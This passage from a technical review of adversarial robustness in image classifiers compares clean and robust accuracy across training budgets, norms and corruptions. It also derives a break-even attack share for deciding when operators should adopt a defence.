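Two papers avoid most of these difficulties by running their own tests of both the standard and robust versions. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a standard and an adversarial version of each network on the same images with the same schedule. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, compared pretrained vision transformers before and after adversarial training. Every standard network in the table had a robust accuracy of 0.01% or less at 8/255.

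| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy, standard → adversarial | L | G | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.1% → 84.1% | 11.0 | +43.1 | PGD |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 95.4% → 86.4% | 9.0 | +45.1 | PGD |
| ViT-B | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% → 85.0% | 11.2 | +41.2 | AutoAttack |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 75.4% → 55.6% | 19.8 | +20.1 | PGD |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 78.4% → 60.2% | 18.1 | +23.0 | PGD |
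| ViT-B | CIFAR-100 | 86.1% → 64.1% | 22.0 | +22.6 | AutoAttack |

These losses in clean accuracy are larger than VanillaBench's matched averages on both datasets, which makes sense if leaderboard entries were carefully tuned and, in many cases, trained on extra data. Ordinary adversarial training on the standard CIFAR-10 training set probably lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points, rather than 7.6. The trade-off is much worse on CIFAR-100, where nearly one point of clean accuracy is lost for each point of robust accuracy gained.

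### Training for one budget and facing another

All of these figures assume that the attacker uses the budget the model trained for. Hou and Liu trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at five budgets and tested each version at all five, using PGD with 20 steps:

| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
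| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Every adversarially trained network is more accurate than the standard network at every attack budget above zero, so the robustness gain G is positive at all of them. Training at 1/255 provides most of the benefit against weak attacks. It lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises accuracy against attacks of that size by 29 points. Increasing the training budget from 1/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 9 points and accuracy against the weakest attack by 6.5 points, but raises accuracy against the strongest attack by 22.6 points. If the base model is the network trained at 1/255, the network trained at 8/255 has a negative robustness gain at attack budgets of 1/255 and 2/255.

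Hou and Liu propose a single network that covers all the budgets. It takes the expected ε as a second input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal features. During training, they draw a different ε for each example. They report 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy at 8/255, both higher than for the network trained at 8/255 alone. The clean accuracy is only 1.2 points below the standard network's.

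No single setting gives both figures, because the 93.85% clean accuracy requires setting the network's threat level to zero and the 45.16% robust accuracy requires setting it to the attacker's full budget. With the setting fixed at zero, robust accuracy at 8/255 is 11.68%. With it fixed at 8/255, clean accuracy is 87.44%, so L is 7.7 points, still better than the 11.0 points of ordinary adversarial training. Hou and Liu acknowledge that their method requires knowing the threat level. The advantage also doesn't extend to Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where their WideResNet scored 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the one trained at that budget.

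Adversarial training with single-step attacks takes little compute but can fail completely at larger perturbation budgets. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with single-step FGSM examples and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. At 4/255, the network had 87.9% clean and 61.6% robust accuracy. At 8/255, it had 84.9% clean accuracy, the highest of the four single-step methods compared, but 0.0% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was about 10 points lower than a standard network's, with no gain in robustness, and clean accuracy alone did not reveal the failure.

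### Other norms

A change of norm can matter more than a change of budget, as some simple geometry shows. No single entry of a perturbation can be larger than its ℓ2 length. A network that withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255 must therefore also withstand every ℓ2 change up to 8/255, or about 0.031. But the usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, sixteen times as large. In the other direction, a network that withstands every ℓ2 change up to 0.5 on a CIFAR image is sure to withstand ℓ∞ changes only up to

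0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009,

or about 2.3/255. A network may do better than these guarantees, but only an attack in the second norm can measure that. Hou and Liu cite two papers from 2019, by Kang and colleagues and by Tramèr and Boneh, for the finding that models trained against one threat do much worse against others.

Training on visible changes can produce robustness that is just as specific. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ImageNet networks on photographs overlaid with translucent geometric patterns. The networks became robust to patterns with new shapes but not to patterns with new colours.

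### Common corruptions

Noise, blur and bad weather also alter images, though nobody chooses them to cause mistakes. Wang, Ding and Wang tested ViT-B on standard sets of corrupted images at the highest severity:

| Corrupted test set | Standard | Adversarially trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 77.0% | 69.6% | −7.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 55.0% | 43.8% | −11.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 35.2% | 19.5% | −15.7 |

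Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network less sensitive to corruption. Its accuracy dropped by 15.5 points between clean and corrupted images, compared with 19.3 for the standard network. But the robust network was 11.2 points less accurate on clean images, so it was still 7.4 points less accurate on corrupted ones.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, RobustBench reports higher accuracy on corrupted images for some robust models than for its standard model. The standard WideResNet-28-10 scores 73.5%, averaged over all severities. Two WideResNet-70-16 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness at 8/255 score 76.4% and 81.8%, despite lower clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues likewise found that robust models tended to do better on corruptions, especially those trained for ℓ2 robustness.

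The choice of base model may explain the disagreement. ViT-B was trained on ImageNet before CIFAR, and without any defence it scored higher at the worst severity than RobustBench's standard network did on average. Adversarial training therefore had less room to raise ViT-B's score and more room to lower it. The robust models on the leaderboard are also much larger than the standard one, so part of their lead may be due to size rather than the defence.

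Croce and colleagues also found that robust models were mostly underconfident. Their predicted probabilities were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the standard model. Rescaling the outputs removed most of this error. ℓ∞ training also made models worse at recognising when an image belonged to none of their classes.

### Losses that fall on particular classes

An average drop of 6 points in clean accuracy could mean that every class loses 6 points, or that one class loses far more. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) show how the second can happen when one class is rarer than the other. They consider linear classifiers with unlimited data, where each class is normally distributed.

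In one example, each input has 4 strong features with means of ±1 and 48 weak features with means of ±0.5, where the sign depends on the class. All the features have variance 1, and one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other. The attacker can shift each feature by 0.75, which is enough to reverse the signs of the weak features' means, so the best robust classifier ignores those features.

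With m strong features of mean η, a budget of ε and a class ratio of r, the best robust classifier mislabels clean inputs from the rarer class at a rate of

Φ( ln r / (2(η − ε)√m) − η√m ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term comes from the classifier's preference for the common class. An attacker who can cancel most of the evidence (ε close to η) makes η − ε small, so the classifier has to rely more on which class is common. Here the two terms are both 2 and cancel, which gives an error of Φ(0), or 50%. The best standard classifier gets fewer than 0.1% of either class wrong, and the robust one is just as accurate on the common class.

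Clean accuracy falls by 50 points on the rarer class but by only 6 points overall, because that class makes up about 12% of the inputs. In this model, robustness lowers accuracy on both classes by the same amount when they are equally common.

CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, but robust accuracy still varies greatly from class to class. Croce and colleagues found that accuracy on deer images fell especially sharply under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks. Models with higher overall robust accuracy generally had smaller differences between classes, although some training methods widened them. An operator who cares about one class should therefore ask for A, R, L and G for that class.

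### Robust models as a source of attacks

A robust model can also make other people's models easier to attack. *Defense That Attacks* trained 36 ImageNet architectures adversarially and compared them with standard versions. In the main test, it computed perturbations on standard and robust versions of four small architectures and applied them to eight larger ones. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 images with perturbations of size 16/255.

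| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% | +15.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% | −13.4 |

Robust surrogates were the better choice for attacking both adversarially trained and standard targets. Under attacks that use them, the adversarially trained targets are 13.4 points less accurate than the standard ones, so the defence has a negative gain. Some of that deficit comes from lower accuracy on clean images. The robust DenseNet-121 in the same collection, for example, labels only 63.5% of clean images correctly. The attack budget was also eight times the training budget of 2/255, so these models were not trained against perturbations that large.

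The paper proposes that adversarially trained networks rely on features of the whole object, such as a bird's head and legs, while standard networks rely more on texture and background. Perturbations that damage the shared object features should then fool many networks. The paper's evidence, a set of maps showing which pixels influenced each network, fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The result for standard targets conflicts with other work. Croce and colleagues found that examples made on robust CIFAR-10 models transferred poorly to standard ones, and in Fenaux and colleagues' figures, standard surrogates did far more damage to undefended targets than defended surrogates did. The difference may come from the small perturbation budget used for training in *Defense That Attacks*. A network trained at 2/255 may be similar enough to standard networks for its adversarial examples to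 fool them, while one trained at 8/255 may not be. All three studies found that robust surrogates work well against robust targets, so anyone who publishes a robust model's weights gives attackers a useful tool against similar models.

### More data and larger models

Clean and robust accuracy have both risen since Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. The top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), is a WideResNet-94-16 trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the 2017 network. Zimmerli and colleagues report that Bartoldson and colleagues also found that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images fool people as well.

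This is clear progress over earlier robust models, but the remaining loss of clean accuracy is uncertain. It is 5.8 points against the best standard model and 2.3 against a standard WideResNet-28-10. Neither comparison uses a standard WideResNet-94-16 trained on the same 300 million images, which would be needed to tell whether the trade-off is disappearing or more data simply helps both kinds of training.

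Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 vision models, nearly all without adversarial training, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks included geometric patterns, corruptions and changes of artistic style, with no limit on the size of the change. The attack success rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in data, so going from the smallest dataset to the largest, which has about 18,000 times as many images, would lower it by about 13 points. The rate fell by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size.

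Larger models in the study also tended to be trained on more data, so the simple trends for model size and data size partly measure the same thing. The study suggests that standard base models are becoming harder to fool with visible changes, but it contains no evidence about small worst-case perturbations.

### Methods said to raise both accuracies

Papers on adversarial training often report improvements in both clean and robust accuracy, usually over another robust model. Wang and colleagues, for instance, turned the findings of *Robust Alignment* into a training method called RAAT. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT averages 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% robust accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for ordinary adversarial training with PGD. These gains of 0.8 and 1.2 points are useful to anyone who has already decided on adversarial training.

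All the models the paper compares with RAAT are adversarially trained too. A standard ResNet-18 has 95.1% clean accuracy in Hou and Liu and 93.0% in VanillaBench, so RAAT's clean accuracy is still 9 to 11 points below that of a standard model. RAAT's gains over other robust methods are also uneven. On WideResNet-28-10, TRADES has slightly higher robust accuracy than RAAT (51.88% against 51.76%), though its clean accuracy is about two points lower.

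Wang, Ding and Wang include the undefended network in their comparison. Their method updates only the roughly 5% of the pretrained network's weights that respond most strongly to attacked images. On ViT-B, it gave 82.6% clean accuracy, 2.5 points below full adversarial training and 13.7 below the original network. Robust accuracy was 41.6%, almost the same as with full adversarial training. Combining the method with TRADES raised clean accuracy to 87.0%, with 41.0% robust accuracy. The main benefit is lower memory use during training, and they acknowledge that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy remains.

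Mixed classifiers take a different approach by running a standard network and a robust one together. In the simplest version, the output is a weighted average of their probabilities,

α·h(x) + (1 − α)·g(x),

where h is the robust network, g is the standard one and α is between 0 and 1. On clean images the standard network can correct some of the robust one's mistakes. Under attack it may be completely wrong, but its probabilities can't exceed 1, so its influence has a limit. If the robust network gives the true label a probability that is more than (1 − α)/α above that of every other label, the mixture is right whatever the standard network says. With α = 0.8, the required margin is 0.25.

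Robust networks' underconfidence is a handicap in mixing, because even their correct answers may have small margins. MixedNUTS, which ranks third on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, transforms the networks' scores nonlinearly before mixing them and needs no further training. Bunzel says it loses the least clean accuracy of any model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, 4.3 points relative to the best standard model. However, the implied clean accuracy, 95.23%, seems to be that of Adaptive Smoothing, a related mixed classifier. Either way, a mixture comes closer to standard accuracy on that leaderboard than any purely adversarially trained network.

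A mixture of a standard and a robust network should be compared with the standard network to measure the loss in clean accuracy, and with the robust network to measure the loss in robust accuracy. The mixture also has to run both networks on every image. Its standard network may remain a weak point against transfer attacks, as Djilani and colleagues suspected of the combined model they tested.

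## When a defence should not be adopted

Whether an operator should adopt a defence depends on how often attackers alter the classifier's inputs and how much harm the resulting errors do, as well as on G and L.

### The break-even attack share

Let q be the share of inputs that attackers have altered, and suppose that an error on an altered input costs w times as much as an ordinary one. Per 100 inputs, the defence adds (1 − q)L ordinary errors and prevents qG errors under attack. It is worthwhile when

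qwG > (1 − q)L.

If G and L are both positive, solving for q gives the break-even attack share:

q* = L/(L + wG).

The table applies this to three CIFAR-10 results from earlier sections.

| Defence | L | G | q* at w = 1 | q* at w = 10 | q* at w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 7.9 | 42.3 | 15.7% | 1.8% | 0.19% |
| Adversarial training plus unlabelled images | 5.5 | 59.0 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
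| MeanSparse, as measured by AutoAttack | 0.05 | 1.57 | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The q* in the MeanSparse row is sensitive to small errors in the measured loss of clean accuracy. That loss is 0.05 points, or five images out of 10,000. If the true loss were 0.3 points, q* at w = 1 would be 16%.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, derive a special case. They favour the defence by assuming that every attack on the standard model succeeds and that attacks have no effect on the robust one. Under these assumptions, the break-even share at w = 1 is L/A_base. In their example, a standard model is 95% accurate and attackers alter 1% of inputs, so a robust model needs at least 94.05% clean accuracy to break even, a loss of no more than 0.95 points. Bunzel found exact standard counterparts for 41 robust models on the CIFAR-10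 ℓ∞ leaderboard. The smallest loss among them was 2.18 points, so none would meet this threshold.

The break-even share is higher for slow defences. If the extra computing per 100 inputs is as undesirable as d ordinary errors, the share becomes (L + d)/(L + wG). With MeanSparse's accuracy figures, w = 1 and d = 1, it would rise from 3.1% to 65%. If d is larger than wG, the share exceeds 100% and the defence is never worthwhile.

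An operator may have any of five grounds for rejecting a defence:

- It lowers both clean and robust accuracy.
- Its gain disappears under the strongest known attack.
- Another defence offers more for the same clean cost or computing time.
- The break-even share is higher than any plausible rate of attack.
- The losses fall on the inputs or classes that matter most.

### Worse on both accuracies

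If G is zero or negative and L is positive, the defence is not justified at any attack share. It adds errors on ordinary inputs without reducing errors under attack. Even if attackers altered every input, the defended classifier would at best match the base model's error rate.

The formula does not give a meaningful threshold when L is positive and G is negative. For example, adversarial training on 500 images gave Clarysse and colleagues' ResNet34 an L of 8 and a G of −2, for which the formula returns 133% at w = 1 and −67% at w = 10. Someone could mistake −67% for a threshold that every real attack rate exceeds, and adopt a defence that does only harm.

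A defence should not be adopted if reliable measurements show that it makes the base model less robust. A loss too small to distinguish from chance is weaker evidence of harm, but an operator can still reject a defence that has drawbacks and no visible gain. When Croce and colleagues tested HD, robust accuracy stayed at 59.2% on one base model and rose from 45.0% to 45.2% on another. HD also makes inference 46 times slower.

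When both G and L are negative, the test is reversed, and a defence is worth adopting only if attacks are rare enough. Mahmood and colleagues measured an L of −1.5 for ADP and a G of −11.2 against their best-informed attacker. With these values, ADP does better than the undefended network if attackers alter less than 12% of inputs at w = 1, or less than 1.3% at w = 10. An operator might choose ADP for its slightly higher accuracy on unaltered inputs, but not for protection against attacks.

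### A gain that disappears under a stronger attack

A stronger attack erased MeanSparse's 1.57-point gain, so the 3.1% in the table no longer applies. The reversal was larger for SODEF. Its developers added it to a WideResNet-70-16 with 66.56% robust accuracy and reported 71.28%, a gain of 4.7 points. When Croce and colleagues took the worse result of AutoAttack and a transfer attack for each image, the defended model scored 64.20%, which is 2.4 points below the undefended model.

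Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, object to judging defences only by the strongest attacker. They see value in a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common. If so, G should be an average over the attackers an operator expects. On CIFAR-10, AID-purifier gained 6.7 points against perturbations computed without it and lost 5.5 under direct attack. If a share s of attacks target the purifier directly, the average is

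G = 6.7(1 − s) − 5.5s,

which falls to zero when s is 55%, before counting any clean cost.

An operator can rarely measure s, and it may rise once attackers learn about the defence. Some defences, such as the anti-adversary layer, also fail against attackers who know nothing about them. An operator should therefore reject a defence by default when likely attackers could run the stronger attack. If they couldn't, the operator can use the gain against weaker attackers, but should expect it to shrink.

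### A better use of the same accuracy

A defence can pass the break-even test against a standard network and still be a poor choice. The score-based purifier, for example, has about the same clean accuracy as Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network (86.9% against 87.3%), but its robust accuracy is 12 points lower. The two evaluations used different attacks and test samples, but these differences are probably not enough to explain the gap.

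*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends plotting the alternative models together by their accuracy on clean and attacked inputs. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model improves one accuracy without lowering the other. An operator can discard every model off the front, but needs an estimate of the share of inputs that will be attacks to choose among the rest.

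The right comparison is then with the next-best defence. Here are the break-even shares for Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, assuming attacks at 8/255 and w = 1:

| Change in training budget | L | G | q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to 1/255 | 2.0 | 20.5 | 8.9% |
| 1/255 to 2/255 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 19.6% |
| 2/255 to 4/255 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 24.8% |
| 4/255 to 8/255 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 40.4% |
| None to 8/255 directly | 11.0 | 43.1 | 20.3% |

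If attackers alter 30% of inputs, the network trained at 4/255 makes 27.1 errors per 100 inputs, compared with 28.2 for the network trained at 8/255 and 33.4 for the standard network. Someone who compared only the last two would choose the network trained at 8/255.

The alternative may not involve machine learning. Raff and colleagues suggest making users register before they can query a model, adding hand-written rules, and retraining often enough that attacks go out of date. These measures reduce q without necessarily lowering clean accuracy, though they can inconvenience users. In one of their cases, fraudsters obtained $77 million by using stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's facial recognition. For this case, Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys.

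### How often attackers alter inputs

There is little published evidence on real attack rates. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined phishing pages from a security company whose detector had been uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most were simply unlike the detector's training data.

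Vassilev and colleagues describe a phishing study by the same team in which 100 of 4,600 uncertain samples, or 2.2%, were adversarial. The attackers used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The 2.2% is not an estimate of q, because it leaves out every page that the detector classified confidently. Those pages may be most of its traffic, and they include any attacks that made it confidently wrong.

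The largest count in the NIST report comes from ID.me, a face recognition service used by US state agencies. It recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. Without the total number of checks, the share that were attacks can't be calculated. The attempts also involved masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. A gain measured at 8/255 is little evidence of protection against a mask, so q should include only attacks of the kind used to measure G.

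Newer work still lacks evidence of how often real attacks occur. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats a statement from earlier work by Apruzzese that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It also describes most defences against such attacks as expensive with a low return. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives more reason for concern, because its attack works on a deployed system by changing just a few bytes in a file. This establishes a weakness, but not how often criminals exploit it.

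The attacks that do occur may also do less damage than white-box tests suggest, which raises the break-even share. Since G can't exceed A_base − R_base − L, at w = 1

q* ≥ L/(A_base − R_base).

Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. An attack that overturned a third of a 95%-accurate model's correct labels would lower its accuracy by about 31 points. A defence with an L of 7.9 would then need an attack share of at least 25% to break even, even if it stopped every attack. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) reports that realistic, low-effort evasion attempts degraded phishing detectors by 3–10%. If the top of that range meant a loss of 10 percentage points of accuracy, the same defence would need an attack share of at least 79%.

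Operators can estimate how common attacks are by having people check a random sample of predictions, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If a sample of n inputs contains no attacks, the true share of attacks is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a share of 1.8% takes about 165 inputs, and ruling out 0.19% takes about 1,600. Reviewers may miss a small perturbation but can still see that a label is wrong, so the sample's error rate also limits how common successful attacks can be.

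Some defences fail this test even with a large gain. Odds gained 31.9 points in Mahmood and colleagues' strongest adaptive test, which is above their 25-point threshold. But it also lost 21.4 points of clean accuracy, so at w = 1 it breaks even only if attackers alter 40% of inputs. This is a weaker reason to reject a defence when errors under attack are very harmful, because the break-even share is then much lower, and few operators can be sure that attackers alter less than one input in 500.

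### Losses on the inputs that matter

An average clean cost treats all ordinary errors as equally serious. If class c makes up a share π_c of the inputs, loses L_c points of clean accuracy and has an error cost of v_c, the operator should replace L with

Σ_c π_c · v_c · L_c.

A hypothetical defence with a G of 40 loses 50 points on a class that makes up 12% of inputs and nothing elsewhere, much like the theoretical example from Hu and colleagues. L is therefore 6, and q* is 13% at w = 1. If an error on the rare class is ten times as harmful as one on the common class, the weighted clean loss is 60, and q* rises to 60% if the whole gain falls on the common class.

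A rare disease or road sign could be such a class. Vassilev and colleagues warn that optimising for robustness may lead to "deteriorated fairness outcomes" as well as lower accuracy. The weighting can also favour a defence that protects the class attackers most want to imitate.

### Should clean accuracy come first?

The main argument for looking at clean accuracy first is that its loss affects ordinary inputs all the time, whereas the robustness gain exists only if somebody attacks. Bunzel compares a 2-point loss to an insurance premium and warns that a 10-point loss may make a model unusable. With G = 42.3 and w = 1, those losses give break-even shares of 4.5% and 19.1%. Raff and colleagues go further and advise most companies against building robust models at present.

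The formula already accounts for most inputs being unaltered, through the factor 1 − q, but it sets no minimum clean accuracy. If a product needs 90% clean accuracy to be useful, a model with 87% is unsuitable at any attack share, and the operator should exclude it before calculating q*.

Bunzel also objects to combining clean and robust accuracy into a single number, because this hides information. The objection is fair if people use q* to rank defences. A defence with an L of 0.05 and a G of 1.57 has the same break-even share as one with an L of 1.35 and a G of 42.3, although the second changes far more decisions. Using q* as a threshold for one proposed change, alongside all four accuracies, is safer.

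### Attackers who respond to weakness

A more serious objection is that q isn't fixed. Robust accuracy measures the worst case for each image, and attackers look for weak systems. A model that nobody attacks today may be attacked often once someone finds a profitable attack. Raff and colleagues accept this despite their general advice. As a company improves its other security, attacking the model may become the easiest way in, so they want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. They see the greatest need in governments, banks and firms whose models other companies build into their products. Antivirus software is another difficult case because anyone can buy a copy and study it.

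Even a small response from attackers can change the decision. With an attack share of 1% and each error under attack counted ten times (w = 10), the adversarial training figures give 14.4 weighted errors per 100 inputs for the standard network and 18.0 for the robust one, so the operator should reject the defence. But if leaving the model undefended raised its attack share to 1.4%, while the defended model's stayed at 1%, their weighted errors would be equal, and any larger difference in attack share would favour the defence.

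The value of w can change too. Raff and colleagues contrast a mistaken loan to an ordinary customer, who may repay it, with a loan to a fraudster who has already moved the money abroad. The costs of these two errors may differ by orders of magnitude. But a classifier error may do no harm if other checks catch the attack. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, where an attacker has to get past several layers that combine machine learning with other methods.

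Worst-case reasoning doesn't always favour adoption. A network with 45.8% robust accuracy still fails on more than half of attacked images. If an attacker can attack ten images and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten attacks fail is 0.458¹⁰, or about 0.04%. A 42-point gain in robust accuracy may therefore delay a successful attack only briefly.

Attackers may also go around the classifier. Raff and colleagues point out that someone who can secretly alter a medical scan could probably alter the patient's record instead, and that malware authors can use ordinary packing tools to hide their code. *SpacePhish* says that real attackers weigh costs against benefits and calls worst-case scenarios "an exception—not the norm".

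It would then be useful to measure how much more time, effort or money the defence makes an attacker spend, but researchers rarely do. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three gave a cost in dollars. Counting queries is a poor substitute. In a 2021 phishing contest, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first.

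Assuming a fixed attack share q is reasonable for a photo-sorting program that nobody profits from fooling. The operator of a fraud or malware detector should consider a range of shares, including those that might occur after a successful attack becomes public. If the defence is worthwhile only at the top of that range, the operator should first try easier ways of reducing q.

### What official guidance leaves open

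NIST doesn't specify how much clean accuracy it is acceptable to lose for a given gain in robust accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on risk tolerance because it depends on the application, and their guidance is voluntary. They expect organisations to accept trade-offs and decide which properties to prioritise. They also want developers to try to break their own defences and to evaluate accuracy and robustness together.

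In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a talk to a software security forum, Vassilev (2025) told organisations that maximising both accuracy and robustness is impossible. The NIST report says only that it "may not be possible", which better fits the unresolved theory. Neither statement specifies which values of q and w an operator should use, so anyone who cites NIST in support of a defence still has to justify those values.

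### Small gains in research and in deployment

A defence's gain can be real, and even pass the break-even test, but still be too small to justify adopting it. If MeanSparse's 1.57-point gain had held up, it would prevent about 310 errors per million inputs at an attack share of 5% and w = 1, after subtracting the errors it adds on clean inputs. That might not justify the work of testing and maintaining the change. Adversarial training, at an attack share of 20%, would prevent a net 21,000 or so errors per million inputs.

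Researchers can reasonably apply a lower standard. A gain of one or two points that survives adaptive attacks may reveal a mechanism that someone can strengthen or combine with adversarial training. The latent-distribution purifier's small gain, for example, is worth explaining, though no operator should rely on that defence. Croce and colleagues suggest that even slow inference could become an advantage if it forced attackers to use more computing time than the defender.

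Raff and colleagues also justify this research on grounds unrelated to real attacks. When tiny changes to an input alter a model's answer, it is unclear what the model has learned, and a defence can help researchers find out even if it is not fit to deploy.
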